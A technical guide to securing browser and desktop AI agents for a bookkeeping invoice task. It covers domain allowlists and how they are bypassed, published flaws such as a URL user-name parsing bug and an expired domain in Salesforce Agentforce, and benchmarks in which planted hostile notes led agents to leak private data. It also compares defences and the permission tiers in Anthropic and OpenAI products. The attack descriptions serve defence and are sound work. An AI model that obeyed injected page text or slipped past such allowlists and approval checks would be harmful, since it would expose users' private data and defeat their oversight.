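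When a list exceeds 100 entries, Browser Use switches to a faster lookup that does not support patterns. An allowlist with wildcards would then refuse sites it used to permit, and somebody would notice when the task failed. But if a blocklist used wildcards, the agent could reach the sites they were meant to block, without any visible error. The faster lookup also treats a domain with and without "www." as the same, although browsers treat them as separate origins.

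Two settings sound like domain allowlists but don't limit which sites the browser may visit. In Browser Use's cloud service, an operator can attach allowed domains to a password. Those domains restrict where the agent may type that password and are "not a browser-wide navigation or network allowlist", as Browser Use warns. A host name in this setting also covers its subdomains, unlike in the framework's own navigation setting. Playwright MCP's allowed hosts setting controls which hosts its own server may serve from. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) reports that versions of Playwright MCP before 0.0.40 did not check the origin of incoming connections, so a malicious web page could send commands to the tool. Updating to version 0.0.40 or later fixes this.

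### Redirects, tabs, frames, downloads and background requests

A redirect is a reply that sends the browser to another address. Websites often use redirects, for instance to count clicks on links in email. The software should check each address in a chain of redirects against the allowlist before the browser requests it, because the request itself may deliver data to an unlisted server.

The allowlist also needs to apply to new tabs and windows, because a link may open in one and a harness that monitors only the original tab would not check it. The operator can test this with a harmless link that opens an unlisted site in a new tab.

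Frames are harder to restrict because the agent may read a frame's text without navigating to its site. Browserbase does not check frames against its allowlist. Browser Use disables support for frames from other origins by default, which suits the invoice task. An agent that has to complete a payment form in another company's frame would need that support enabled, and the operator should then add that company's domain to the allowlist.

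Pages also fetch images, scripts and data in the background. Browserbase does not check these requests, and each one can carry information out in its URL. Applying the navigation allowlist to them would break many sites unless the operator added every company that supplies fonts or scripts, and the agent could then open those companies' pages. Two lists work better, a short one in the browser for pages and a longer one at the network level for everything else.

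AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) sets up such a list in a network firewall, which blocks and logs connections to any domain the operator hasn't listed. The firewall checks the server name indication, the host name that a browser sends, normally unencrypted, when it opens a secure connection. An ordinary browser sends the real name, but another program on the machine could send a permitted name while connecting elsewhere. AWS (2025) introduced a separate proxy that protects against this. AWS calls filtering by name the first layer of defence. It should not be the only layer for an agent that can start its own programs.

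The operator has to decide whether to allow downloads from each site. Browser Use accepts all downloads by default and saves PDF files automatically instead of displaying them, so opening an invoice may put a file on the machine. OpenAI's site rules have separate settings for uploads and downloads. For the invoice task, the operator could allow downloads from mail.example and block uploads to both sites, because the agent only has to type five fields into a draft.

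An address that begins with file:// opens a file on the computer instead of a website, and Browserbase does not apply its allowlist to such addresses. Microsoft blocked them by default in version 0.0.55 of Playwright MCP. An operator should refuse every scheme that the task does not use. The bookkeeper's task uses only https.

Even a carefully configured allowlist may be bypassed. Playwright's makers describe their origin lists as a convenience for catching unintended access and "not a security boundary", and say that someone can deliberately work around them. Playwright's *Networking and Security*, an older page, tells users never to browse untrusted content with the tool, because a page might escape the browser and run code on the machine. An inbox that accepts email from anyone contains untrusted content. A company that uses Playwright MCP for the invoice task should therefore run it on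 a separate machine and also enforce the allowlist at the network level.

### Eight addresses under the invoice policy

The table below assumes that the list contains only https://mail.example and https://books.example, with exact hosts and the usual port.

| Address | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| https://books.example/bills/new | Allow | The scheme, host and port match; the path does not affect the origin |
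| http://books.example/bills/new | Refuse | The connection is unencrypted, so someone on the network could alter the page |
| https://books.example:8443/ | Refuse | The port differs, and a different program may answer there |
| https://mybooks.example/ | Refuse | The name has the same ending but belongs to a separate domain |
| https://books.example.billing.example/ | Refuse | The owner of billing.example controls this host, whatever precedes that name |
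| https://files.mail.example/118 | Refuse until listed | It is a subdomain; the operator can add it if attachments are there |
| https://mail.example/out/204, redirecting to https://portal.example/ | Allow the first request, refuse the next | The destination is not on the list |
| An https address with books.example in the user-name part and another host after it | Refuse | The browser connects to the host, and the user name has no bearing on where it goes |

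A developer can turn these rows into automatic tests. In a copy of Browser Use's test code, one test checks that a pattern for a domain's subdomains does not match a longer name with the same ending, and another checks that an entry without a scheme does not allow plain http. The operator should run such tests on the complete system, because the browser may be able to reach an address without calling the matching function.

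### Published flaws and their fixes

The last row of the table comes from a flaw in Browser Use versions 0.1.28 to 0.1.44. A web address can include a user name before the host. The code that checked addresses against the allowlist could mistake text in the user name for the domain, while the browser went to the actual host. An attacker who got the agent to open a link with an allowed domain in the user name could therefore send it to any site despite the allowlist.

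GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) describes the flaw's implications as severe and credits researchers at ARIMLABS.AI, who found it while reading the source code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a medium score of 4.0. That score fits a deployment with other safeguards, but the flaw removed the main protection for operators who relied mostly on the allowlist.

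Version 0.1.45 fixed the error. Checkmarx's *Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions* describes a wider class of such errors, in which software makes a security decision on the assumption that an address is in its standard form. Developers can avoid such errors by parsing each address with the same rules as the browser, comparing only the resulting scheme, host and port, and passing the browser the parsed address instead of the original text. They can also refuse every address that contains a user name, because few ordinary tasks need one.

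Checking redirects only at the first hop also lets the browser reach unlisted sites, because a permitted site can pass the check and then forward the browser elsewhere. Any listed site that forwards visitors to an address they choose weakens the list in this way. The operator can fix this by checking every hop, or by placing a network filter behind the browser that blocks the final connection if the address is unlisted.

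An allowlist can also fail because an entry is out of date, even if the code that enforces it works correctly. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a weakness that researchers at Noma Security reported in July 2025 in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Salesforce's list of permitted domains still included one whose registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. A stranger could submit text through a public web form that led an agent to put customer data in the address of an image at that domain. When the browser requested the image, it would send the data to the domain's new owner.

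Agentforce isn't an interface agent, but any domain allowlist has the same weakness, because it matches names without checking who currently owns them. Salesforce recovered the expired domain and began checking the addresses that agents produce against a list of trusted ones (The Hacker News, 2025). ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates that enforcement to 8 September, six weeks after the vulnerability report. Enforcement stops agents from using unlisted domains, but it would not help if another listed domain expired.

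TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an entry on the trusted list applies to the whole Salesforce organisation, not just to its agents. An administrator who adds a domain to get one agent working therefore also allows it for everything else in the organisation. Administrators can limit the damage from a bad entry by restricting what the domain may supply, for example to images.

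### Keeping the list current

Anthropic suggests a pilot with a few employees and a restrictive list, followed by gradual expansion. Removals need a schedule because people complain about missing sites but not about entries the company no longer needs. The intervals below would suit a small company with a few agents, and a larger one might automate most of the checks.

- After every update to the browser, extension or agent framework, rerun the address tests and read the release notes for changes in matching rules or defaults.
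- Every week, read the log of refused addresses. A repeated refusal of a known service may mean that the list lacks a host, while an unfamiliar address that appeared just after the agent read an email deserves investigation. Don't add a site merely because the agent keeps trying to reach it.
- Every month, check who owns each listed domain and when its registration expires. Review the sites that users have permanently approved, and revoke the ones they no longer need.
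- Every quarter, compare the list with the traffic of the past three months. Remove any entry that no task has used, and ask the person who requested each remaining wildcard to justify it.
- Whenever a supplier changes software, a service closes or a company changes hands, review the affected entries the same day.

Removing a domain from an allowlist takes effect only when the running software receives the updated list. AWS's cloud browser reads its policy files when the operator creates the browser or starts a session. According to AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies*, later edits to the files do not carry over. An operator who deletes a lapsed domain from the file must also replace the browser that loaded the old version, because new sessions in that browser can still open the domain.

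## Controlling what data moves between allowed sites

An allowlist limits which sites the agent can open, but not what data it moves between them. In the invoice task, a fraudster who emails the inbox might get the agent to reply with figures from books.example, without opening a third site. Many accounting services email invoices and statements to customers, so data may also leave through books.example itself.

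The risk is greatest on sites that both show strangers' text and publish what the agent types. A company might have good reasons to allow GitHub, for example, but anyone can comment on a public project there and read the agent's reply. Removing such sites from the list would prevent the agent from doing work that depends on them. The operator also needs a rule that specifies which data the agent may move from each source (the site where it reads the data) to each destination (the site where it enters the data).

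### How often agents carry private data across

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure this. It combines ten categories of source, including banking, email and insurance accounts, with five destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), making 50 pairs. Most of the pages are imitations filled with invented personal data.

In each attack run, the agent first does an ordinary task that involves private data at the source. The user then gives it an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment, at the destination, where the researchers have planted a hostile note. They record a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data requested in the note, so partial leaks don't count.

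The researchers ran each pair 100 times on three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS). With handwritten notes, violation rates ranged from 3% to 100% and varied widely by destination. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data from a recruiting portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten sources. When another model refined the notes over repeated attempts, the Reddit rates for the same setup rose from 3–42% to 31–73%.

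The researchers ran each pair only three times on Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because both are closed products that they had to operate by hand. A result of one in three or two in three reveals little about one pair, but pooling the runs helps. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, including 12 of 30 on GitHub and 29 of 30 on Google Forms. Comet leaked it to Google Forms in 87 of 90 runs across three models. Agents may leak data so often on Google Forms because the attacker controls the whole page and the agent is already there to enter data, so one more question looks normal.

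These rates probably overstate the risk from an attacker who knows nothing about the user. The researchers wrote each note to request the data the agent had just handled, which a stranger would have to guess. Guessing is easier for some attackers, such as a fraudster who writes to a company's invoice inbox.

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without an attacker, by asking it to summarize a page that frames private content from another site. The violation rate was 1.00 for all three models and all nine pairs they tried. This was almost inevitable, because the private text is part of the page the user asked about. They saw no violations when the agent visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, with no frame and no hostile note. An operator can address the framed case by withholding frames from the agent unless their origin is on the allowlist.

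### What each browser lets its agent see

An agent can leak only what it has read. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested what the agents in seven browsers could read and do (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They put test pages about a fictional Alice on separate origins and asked each agent about her. The table gives the results that matter most for moving data between sites. It lists Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaves very differently.

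| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Uses past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
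| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |

An agent that can both read another origin's frame and type can be used to steal data. In the researchers' tests on Atlas in Agent Mode, a page took text from a frame inside it, and a frame took text from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because advertisements are often frames and many sites block the first by refusing to let other sites frame their private pages. Comet, Chrome and Claude in Chrome offered the same access, but a simple injected instruction did not work on them, and the researchers did not try to develop a better one.

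According to the University of Washington's summary of the study, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and also the most limited. It only passes the model the text of a page when the user clicks a button, and it could not do the invoice task. The finding is more useful for configuring a capable agent than for choosing a browser, because an operator can switch off frames, extra tabs and memory one at a time.

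A "No" in the table does not prove that the software blocks an action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded what each agent did, and in some cases could not tell whether the software prevented an action or the model declined it. With a different prompt, the model might perform an action it had declined. Vendors may also have changed their products in the months since the tests.

An agent's memory can carry data between allowed sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet answered a question about Alice by combining animals from pages the researchers had visited earlier on different sites. In a company, a figure from one day's accounting work could similarly appear in the next day's correspondence, even if the two sites were never open together. An agent for the invoice task should start each batch with an empty history and no access to past chats.

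The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution and single out Claude in Chrome because it can run its own JavaScript inside pages. Such a script may read or change data on the page without any typing, so checking typed text would not be enough for that product.

### SOPGuard's four steps

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, records where data came from and interrupts the agent before it writes that data to a different origin.

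1. **Label.** The agent opens a supplier's message. SOPGuard stores the text in a separate database with the label https://mail.example.
2. **Propagate.** The invoice lists two charges of 400 and 250, and the agent adds them up. The total of 650 appears nowhere in the message, so it has no label yet. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items the total came from and copies their labels to it. A value based on both sites would get both labels.
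3. **Compare.** The agent is about to type 650 into a draft bill. SOPGuard looks up the labels for that text and compares them with the origin of the open page. The label is mail.example and the page is books.example, so SOPGuard holds the action.
4. **Ask.** A pop-up shows the bookkeeper both origins, with buttons to approve or deny. The agent types the total only if the bookkeeper approves.

Propagation is the difficult step. SOPGuard could do it without a model by giving every new value the labels of all the sites the agent had visited, but once the agent had read one invoice, everything it typed at books.example would trigger a pop-up, including text that came only from books.example.

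Wang and colleagues measured how well the model picks the right labels. The score is the number of labels that appear in both the predicted and correct sets, divided by the number of different labels across the two sets. If the model gave only mail.example when the correct answer was both sites, it would score 0.5. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

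SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with hostile notes and in the framed case. On four sets of tests, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with SOPGuard as without it. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4, for example, the average time on SOPBench's harmless tasks rose from 34.36 to 36.28 seconds. The extra model calls also cost money, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

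The 0.00 depends on how the researchers define a violation. They treat any transfer the user approves as authorised, so the figure shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers, but a hurried user could still approve a bad one. The figure also depends on the model, which supplies some of the labels. The comparison itself is ordinary code, so SOPGuard is only partly a deterministic limit. If the model leaves out a label, private data can pass without a pop-up, and an attacker who targets the labelling can make that more likely.

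Wang and colleagues tried five detectors that scan the destination for hostile text, a seemingly simpler alternative, and found none reliable. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages on any destination but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed at least 41% of the hostile pages. A detector also cannot help when a leak involves no hostile text, as in the framed case.

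SOPGuard has two gaps that matter for the bookkeeper. First, it compares origins, so it would let the agent copy one supplier's prices from a message into a reply to another supplier, because both are at mail.example. Second, its check runs when the agent fills in or types text, but data can also leave in an uploaded file or in the address of a page the agent opens. An operator building something similar should apply the comparison to those actions too.

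### Separating sites to read from sites to write to

Under Google's design, Chrome makes some of these decisions before any data moves. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on pages from read-writable origins. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model, which would prevent the leak that occurred in SOPBench without an attacker.

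A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task, and the agent cannot add an origin unless the function approves it. Google keeps web content away from this function so that a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Chrome also checks URLs that the model generates and allows only known public ones. Without that check, the model could leak private data by putting it in a URL at a permitted site and loading the page.

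This structure works well for tasks like comparing products, where the agent reads ten shops and buys from one. It suits the invoice task less well. Opening a message in webmail usually takes a click, and a message's URL is unlikely to be public, so mail.example would probably have to be read-writable, in the same set as books.example. The design limits data to the writable origins but doesn't specify which way data can move between them, so the agent could still copy figures from books.example into an email. The operator would need a separate block on sending.

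The boundary also depends on how well the system decides which origins are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google doesn't explain how it makes that decision or how well the decision withstands hostile input. Parker says that a variant of a model-based checker reviews new origins, so the browser strictly enforces the sets, but a model helps decide which origins they contain.

According to Parker, the first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google update from August, still describes limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes switches for confirming moves to new origins and for hiding frames in screenshots. Another switch makes Chrome log the server's verdict on a new origin without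 enforcing it. A fourth makes Chrome judge new destinations by site instead of origin, which would generally group books.example with community.books.example. Google may not have turned these switches on, so a company should test its own copy of Chrome with a harmless page and frame.

For business customers, Berschadski also describes data loss prevention rules, which recognise kinds of sensitive data and block their transfer. Google says these rules now apply to agents as well as employees. A company could use one to stop bank account numbers from being sent to mail.example. Such a rule would catch an obvious leak in either kind of session, but it wouldn't recognise a customer list or a profit figure unless someone had described it in advance. Berschadski gives no test results.

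### Checking where a value came from

The controls described so far mostly protect data that leaves a site. The bookkeeper also has to worry about data that arrives, because a wrong bank account number in the company's records can cost more than a leaked invoice total. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each sensitive value in an action, such as the recipient of a payment, against a rule that specifies which sources may supply it.

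A model sets the rules for the task before the agent reads anything untrusted. A rule can require that a value in an action come from the user's request, from a sender the user named and the mail system has authenticated, or from protected fields in the user's own records. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code checks whether the whole value appears in text from an accepted source and blocks the action if it doesn't. Rewording hostile text doesn't affect this check, because the code never interprets the text.

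In Ma and colleagues' tests on a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks on agents using ROPE succeeded in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases across four models. Without a defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, succeeded 49.6% of the time. ROPE also reduced the share of ordinary tasks this agent completed, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

These agents called tools with named inputs, such as a recipient and an amount, so ROPE applies to an interface agent only by analogy. When an agent types "650" at certain coordinates, the harness must first identify the field as the bill's total. It must also convert dates and amounts to a common format before comparing them, and if the agent had added up the total itself, the harness would have to repeat the calculation.

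The idea still works well for a few high-value fields. The harness could accept a supplier's name only if it is already in the company's supplier records, and an invoice number only if it appears in a message from that supplier's authenticated address. "Read supplier invoices" doesn't name any suppliers, so the operator would have to provide the list. These checks would not catch a false amount in a message from a real supplier's mailbox that a fraudster had taken over.

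### Directions and approvals for the invoice task

The bookkeeper's task requires only four fields per invoice to move from mail.example to books.example, and no data to move back. Without changes, SOPGuard would treat this legitimate flow as suspicious every time. If the agent typed each field separately, a batch of 40 invoices could produce 160 pop-ups, which would take the bookkeeper more than 13 minutes to click through at five seconds each. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that frequent prompts lead people to act less securely, so the last of those approvals would provide little protection.

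It makes more sense to approve the flow once for the whole batch, in terms narrow enough for code to check.

| Transfer | Rule | Approvals for 40 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date, from a message to a draft bill | Allow if each value fits its field | One, at the start |
| Any other text from a message to books.example, including bank details | Refuse | None |
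| Anything from books.example to mail.example | Refuse | None |
| Text from one message to a reply or another message | Refuse, because the task sends no mail | None |
| A framed page's text to either site | Withhold the frame unless its origin is listed | None |

The check that a value fits its field should be strict. The harness can require a supplier's name from the existing records, a number for the amount, a valid date, and a short invoice number without spaces. These limits also keep a stranger's sentences out of the accounts, where another agent might read them months later. If a value fails the check, the harness should leave the bill for the bookkeeper to enter by hand instead of showing a pop-up with the suspicious value already filled in.

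The operator can block data from moving from books.example to mail.example without tracking labels by splitting the task into two sessions. In the first, the agent has access only to mail.example and produces a table of invoice details. The harness checks the table and closes the session. The second session starts with an empty history, has access only to books.example, and enters the drafts. The agent never has accounting data in its history while it can reach the mail service, so a hostile message can't get it to leak any. Roesner and Kohlbrenner list isolating agents by origin as a direction for research, but a company can already do it for a task this regular.

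The split prevents the agent from going back to the inbox to look for a correction if it finds at books.example that an invoice number already exists. The agent has to report the duplicate to the bookkeeper, who may spend a minute finding the message.

Some jobs need to send data from the accounts to a supplier, such as a reply giving a payment date. Sending that data should be a separate task with its own permission. The harness can show the bookkeeper the recipient and the exact text, and send the message only after the bookkeeper approves it. Each reply would then need its own approval, which is reasonable for messages that leave the company and can't be taken back.

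## Sorting actions and applications into permission tiers

Opening an invoice and sending a message in the bookkeeper's name may each take one click on mail.example in the same session, but they call for different rules. Operators therefore sort actions into permission tiers, each with a single rule. Three tiers are enough for the invoice task. The agent may take free actions without asking, needs the bookkeeper's approval for others, and may not take prohibited actions even if the bookkeeper would agree.

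### A procedure for sorting actions

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for a browser agent the company later discontinued, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. It gives the example of buying the wrong pair of shoes, which causes only inconvenience, but OpenAI still required safeguards before the agent completed a purchase.

Harm and reversibility are hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to ask narrower questions about each action. The operator can go through the questions below in order and stop at the first yes.

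1. **Does it change the limits themselves?** Examples are adding a site to the allowlist and switching off approvals. Prohibit these actions, because an agent that can take them can get round every other rule.
2. **Does it give someone lasting access?** An outside application's access to the mailbox or a rule that forwards new mail keeps working after the task ends. Prohibit such actions unless granting access is the task.
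3. **Does it spend money?** Prohibit it if the task doesn't involve paying anyone. Otherwise, require approval of the payee and the amount.
4. **Does it send anything out of the account?** Require approval of the recipient and the exact content. OpenAI advises developers to count typing sensitive data into a form as sending it. This is sensible, because a page's scripts can read a field before anyone submits the form.
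5. **Is it hard to undo?** Require approval.

If every answer is no, the action can run without approval. If nobody knows what an action does, it should need approval until someone has tried it on a dummy record.

Whether people can undo an action depends partly on how soon they notice it. Restoring a supplier's old bank details takes a few seconds, but if the agent changes them on Monday and the company pays its bills on Friday, somebody has to notice within four days. The operator should ask who would see the mistake and when.

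Prohibiting an action that the task never needs is also better than asking for approval. Asking gives a fraudster a second chance, because a hurried bookkeeper may approve the action.

| Action in the invoice task | Tier | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a supplier's message | Free | It changes nothing except the unread mark |
| Download an invoice from mail.example into the agent's own folder | Free | The bookkeeper can delete the file, and it stays away from other documents |
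| Save a draft bill | Free, once the batch has approval | The bookkeeper can delete it, and it pays nobody |
| Start a batch that copies four fields per invoice | Needs approval, once | Data moves from one service to another |
| Move entered invoices to an archive folder | Needs approval, once per batch | A mistake could hide an unpaid bill |
| Delete a draft bill | Needs approval | The service may not keep a copy |
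| Reply to a supplier | Needs approval each time, as a separate task | The message leaves the company |
| Pay a bill | Prohibited | It spends money, and the task is only to prepare drafts |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Prohibited | It can redirect every later payment |
| Permanently delete a message | Prohibited | Nobody can undo it, and the task doesn't need it |
| Create a mail-forwarding rule | Prohibited | It gives the recipient lasting access to new mail |
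| Approve an outside application's access | Prohibited | The access outlasts the task |
| Add a site to the allowlist | Prohibited | It changes the limits |

Another company might reasonably place some of these differently. Downloads need no approval here, on the assumption that the agent runs under its own user account. If it runs in the bookkeeper's account, requiring approval makes more sense, although downloading 40 invoices could then trigger 40 prompts. The prohibitions add little work because the bookkeeper would normally pay bills and edit bank details by hand.

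### What Claude in Chrome protects and prohibits

Claude in Chrome users can let the agent act on a site they trust without asking each time. Protected actions still need approval there, and Anthropic's guide lists three: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, and granting authorisations. The guide also has a separate list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode. That list repeats sensitive information and authorisations, adds changes to permission settings, and omits downloads.

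Anthropic prohibits the following actions whatever the user permits:

- making purchases or other financial transactions, including trades
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- permanently deleting emails, files or messages
- giving investment or financial advice
- modifying system files
- completing instructions that come from emails or web content

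Purchases used to need only confirmation. When Anthropic announced its pilot in August 2025, Claude asked the user before "high-risk actions like publishing, purchasing, or sharing personal data". The current guide gives no reason for the change, but a good argument for it is that a ban on purchases works even when the user doesn't notice a scam. In the test with the fake Walmart store described earlier, a confirmation would have protected only a user who noticed that the shop was fake.

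Anthropic's documents don't describe the ban consistently. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Claude won't buy items or create accounts "without your input" when using the browser pane in the company's coding app, which suggests that it may do so with the user's agreement. Yet Anthropic says the pane uses the same safety model as the Chrome extension. An operator who needs purchases to be impossible should give the agent accounts that cannot pay and a browser with no saved card.

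None of the current lists includes sending an email, so a bookkeeper who chooses "always allow" for mail.example can't count on a prompt before the agent sends a message, unless Claude judges that the message contains sensitive information. For the invoice task, this gap matters more than any doubt about purchases. The company should block sending in the browser or at the mail service, as the earlier sections recommend.

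The wording of the lists is also open to interpretation. For example, an invoice total might or might not count as "potentially sensitive information". The agent may interrupt the bookkeeper for every draft if Claude treats totals as sensitive, but otherwise it may also type them into other forms without confirmation. Testing a batch of invented invoices would show how Claude treats typical totals, though the results could change with the next model.

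### Which rules code enforces

A prohibition is a deterministic limit only if ordinary code recognises the action and refuses it. Anthropic writes that Claude "cannot" take prohibited actions, but doesn't explain what stops it. Some of the rules would be easy to put in code, such as those on downloads, which a browser can detect. Others almost certainly need a model's judgement. Applying the rule on financial advice requires interpreting what the agent writes, and enforcing the ban on instructions from emails requires working out why the agent proposed a click, which the click alone doesn't show.

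In the extension's least restrictive mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without pausing for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic also says that some actions require explicit permission in every mode. Both statements could be true if the model itself triggers the permission request. In that case, hostile text that redirects the model could also keep it from making the request.

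Anthropic is more explicit about its desktop feature, computer use, in which Claude operates ordinary applications. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude is trained and instructed not to trade stocks, enter sensitive data or gather facial images. Anthropic warns that these guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them instead of blocking sensitive applications.

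| Rule | What enforces it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| An administrator's list of blocked sites | Software, which stops the agent's tools on those sites |
| A user's list of blocked desktop applications | Software, which automatically denies Claude's requests to use them |
| Review of clicks and typing on outside sites in the coding app's browser pane | Classifiers, which can trigger a prompt in every mode |
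| Avoiding trades and sensitive data on the desktop | The model's training and instructions |
| Protected actions in Claude in Chrome | Not stated |
| Prohibited actions in Claude in Chrome | Not stated |

If an operator can't tell from the documentation whether code or the model enforces a rule, they should assume that the model does. Seeing the agent refuse a prohibited action in a test doesn't prove that code enforces the rule, because the model may have declined before any code had to block the action. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it reported attack tests run only in the extension's autonomous mode, so the results don't measure how well ordinary confirmations work.

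### OpenAI's confirmation levels

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's computer use guide recommends three permission levels to developers who build their own agents. The user must take over for some actions, and the agent must ask immediately before others. For the rest, the user's first request can count as approval if it is explicit. The table compares this advice with Anthropic's lists for Claude in Chrome.

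| Action | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI's advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment | Prohibited | Ask each time |
| Delete data | Prohibited if permanent | Ask each time |
| Send a message as the user | On none of its lists | Ask each time |
| Grant lasting access to an account | Needs approval | Ask each time |
| Enter sensitive data | Needs approval; prohibited for sensitive card and identity data | The first request is enough if it approves that specific use |
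| Get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors | Prohibited | Ask each time |
| Complete a password change | On none of its lists | The user takes over |

OpenAI's arrangement leaves more decisions to the user. It can support tasks such as paying bills, which Claude in Chrome's ban rules out, but its protection depends on how carefully the user checks each action before approving it. Anthropic's stricter treatment of payments suits the invoice task better, while OpenAI's rule for messages covers a gap in Anthropic's lists.

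OpenAI also advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can, then pause for approval immediately before a risky action. The agent may combine several imminent actions in one request, but only if each is well defined. The bookkeeper's single approval for a batch meets this condition because it specifies the fields and both services, while an instruction to "do whatever the invoices require" would be too vague.

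The June guide offers these rules as text for the agent's instructions, so the model may not always follow them. A newer version shows how a developer can enforce some limits in code. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model must open a parcel's details on a practice page. The harness allows screenshots and a left click inside one control, and blocks everything else. In another, the agent may type only the name Mira into a visitor badge form and press the button that creates the badge.

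The parcel exercise also checks the control's position twice, once when it approves the click and again immediately before clicking, because the page can move in between. If the harness approves a click on "Save draft" at books.example and a banner then loads and pushes the page down, the same coordinates might fall on "Pay now". The second check leaves much less time for this to happen.

OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the browser or desktop by writing short programs, which complicates such checks. A single call can contain many actions, loops and conditions, so the harness can't simply look up the tier of each action in advance. The developer can restore the tiers by denying the program direct access to the browser, which would let it press any button, and giving it only a few narrow functions, such as one that saves a draft with four fields.

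ChatGPT combines rules for sites with rules for actions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer and can do jobs such as reconciling invoices and updating accounting records. The user can have ChatGPT ask about each new site, let it approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Under all three settings, the user must still approve consequential actions, such as payments or bookings. This separation is worth copying, because trusting a site isn't a good reason to let an agent do everything there.

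OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "designed to request confirmation" for these actions, but doesn't state whether the model or separate code recognises them. The browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app also asks before using a new site, unless the user has already allowed the host or chosen a looser setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation for sharing personal information, buying and deleting.

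Google's design for Chrome, described in the previous section, sorts origins rather than actions. The set of origins where the agent can act has to include books.example, so the design alone can't distinguish saving a draft there from paying a bill.

### Application tiers on the desktop

Desktop agents need another way of sorting, because the harness often can't tell what a click in an ordinary program will do. Anthropic sorts whole applications. The first time Claude needs an application, a prompt shows the user what level of control Claude would get. The level depends on the application's category, and the user can't change it.

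**View only** applies to browsers and trading platforms, which Claude can see in screenshots but can't click or type in. Anthropic says it caps browsers at this tier to steer Claude towards its dedicated browser tool. The cap probably improves security too, because a tool that clicks at desktop coordinates can't reliably identify the site under the pointer, while the Chrome extension can check the site against a list. On trading platforms, the tier lets Claude read prices without being able to place orders.

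Anthropic's documents differ on trading platforms. The table in its coding app's documentation lists them as view-only, but the help page for Cowork, its tool for office work, lists some investment and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default. The prompt shows users what their own version permits.

**Click only** applies to terminals and code editors. Claude can click and scroll, but it can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. Anthropic again wants to steer Claude to a dedicated tool, here the one that runs commands. That tool can work in a sandbox and has its own permission rules, which commands typed into a terminal window would bypass. Clicking a code editor's "Run" button can still start whatever program is open, so it is safer to deny access to the editor when the task doesn't need it.

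**Full control** applies to every other application, and lets Claude click, type, drag and use shortcuts there. If the bookkeeper used desktop programs for mail and accounting, both would be in this tier, which doesn't distinguish a draft from a payment. To restrict payments, the operator would need an accounting login without permission to make them, or approval rules for individual actions.

View-only access limits Claude's actions in an application, but Claude can still read whatever the application displays. If a browser window shows the company's accounts while Claude has full control of a mail program, Claude could read a figure in the accounts and type it into an email. The bookkeeper should close anything confidential before starting.

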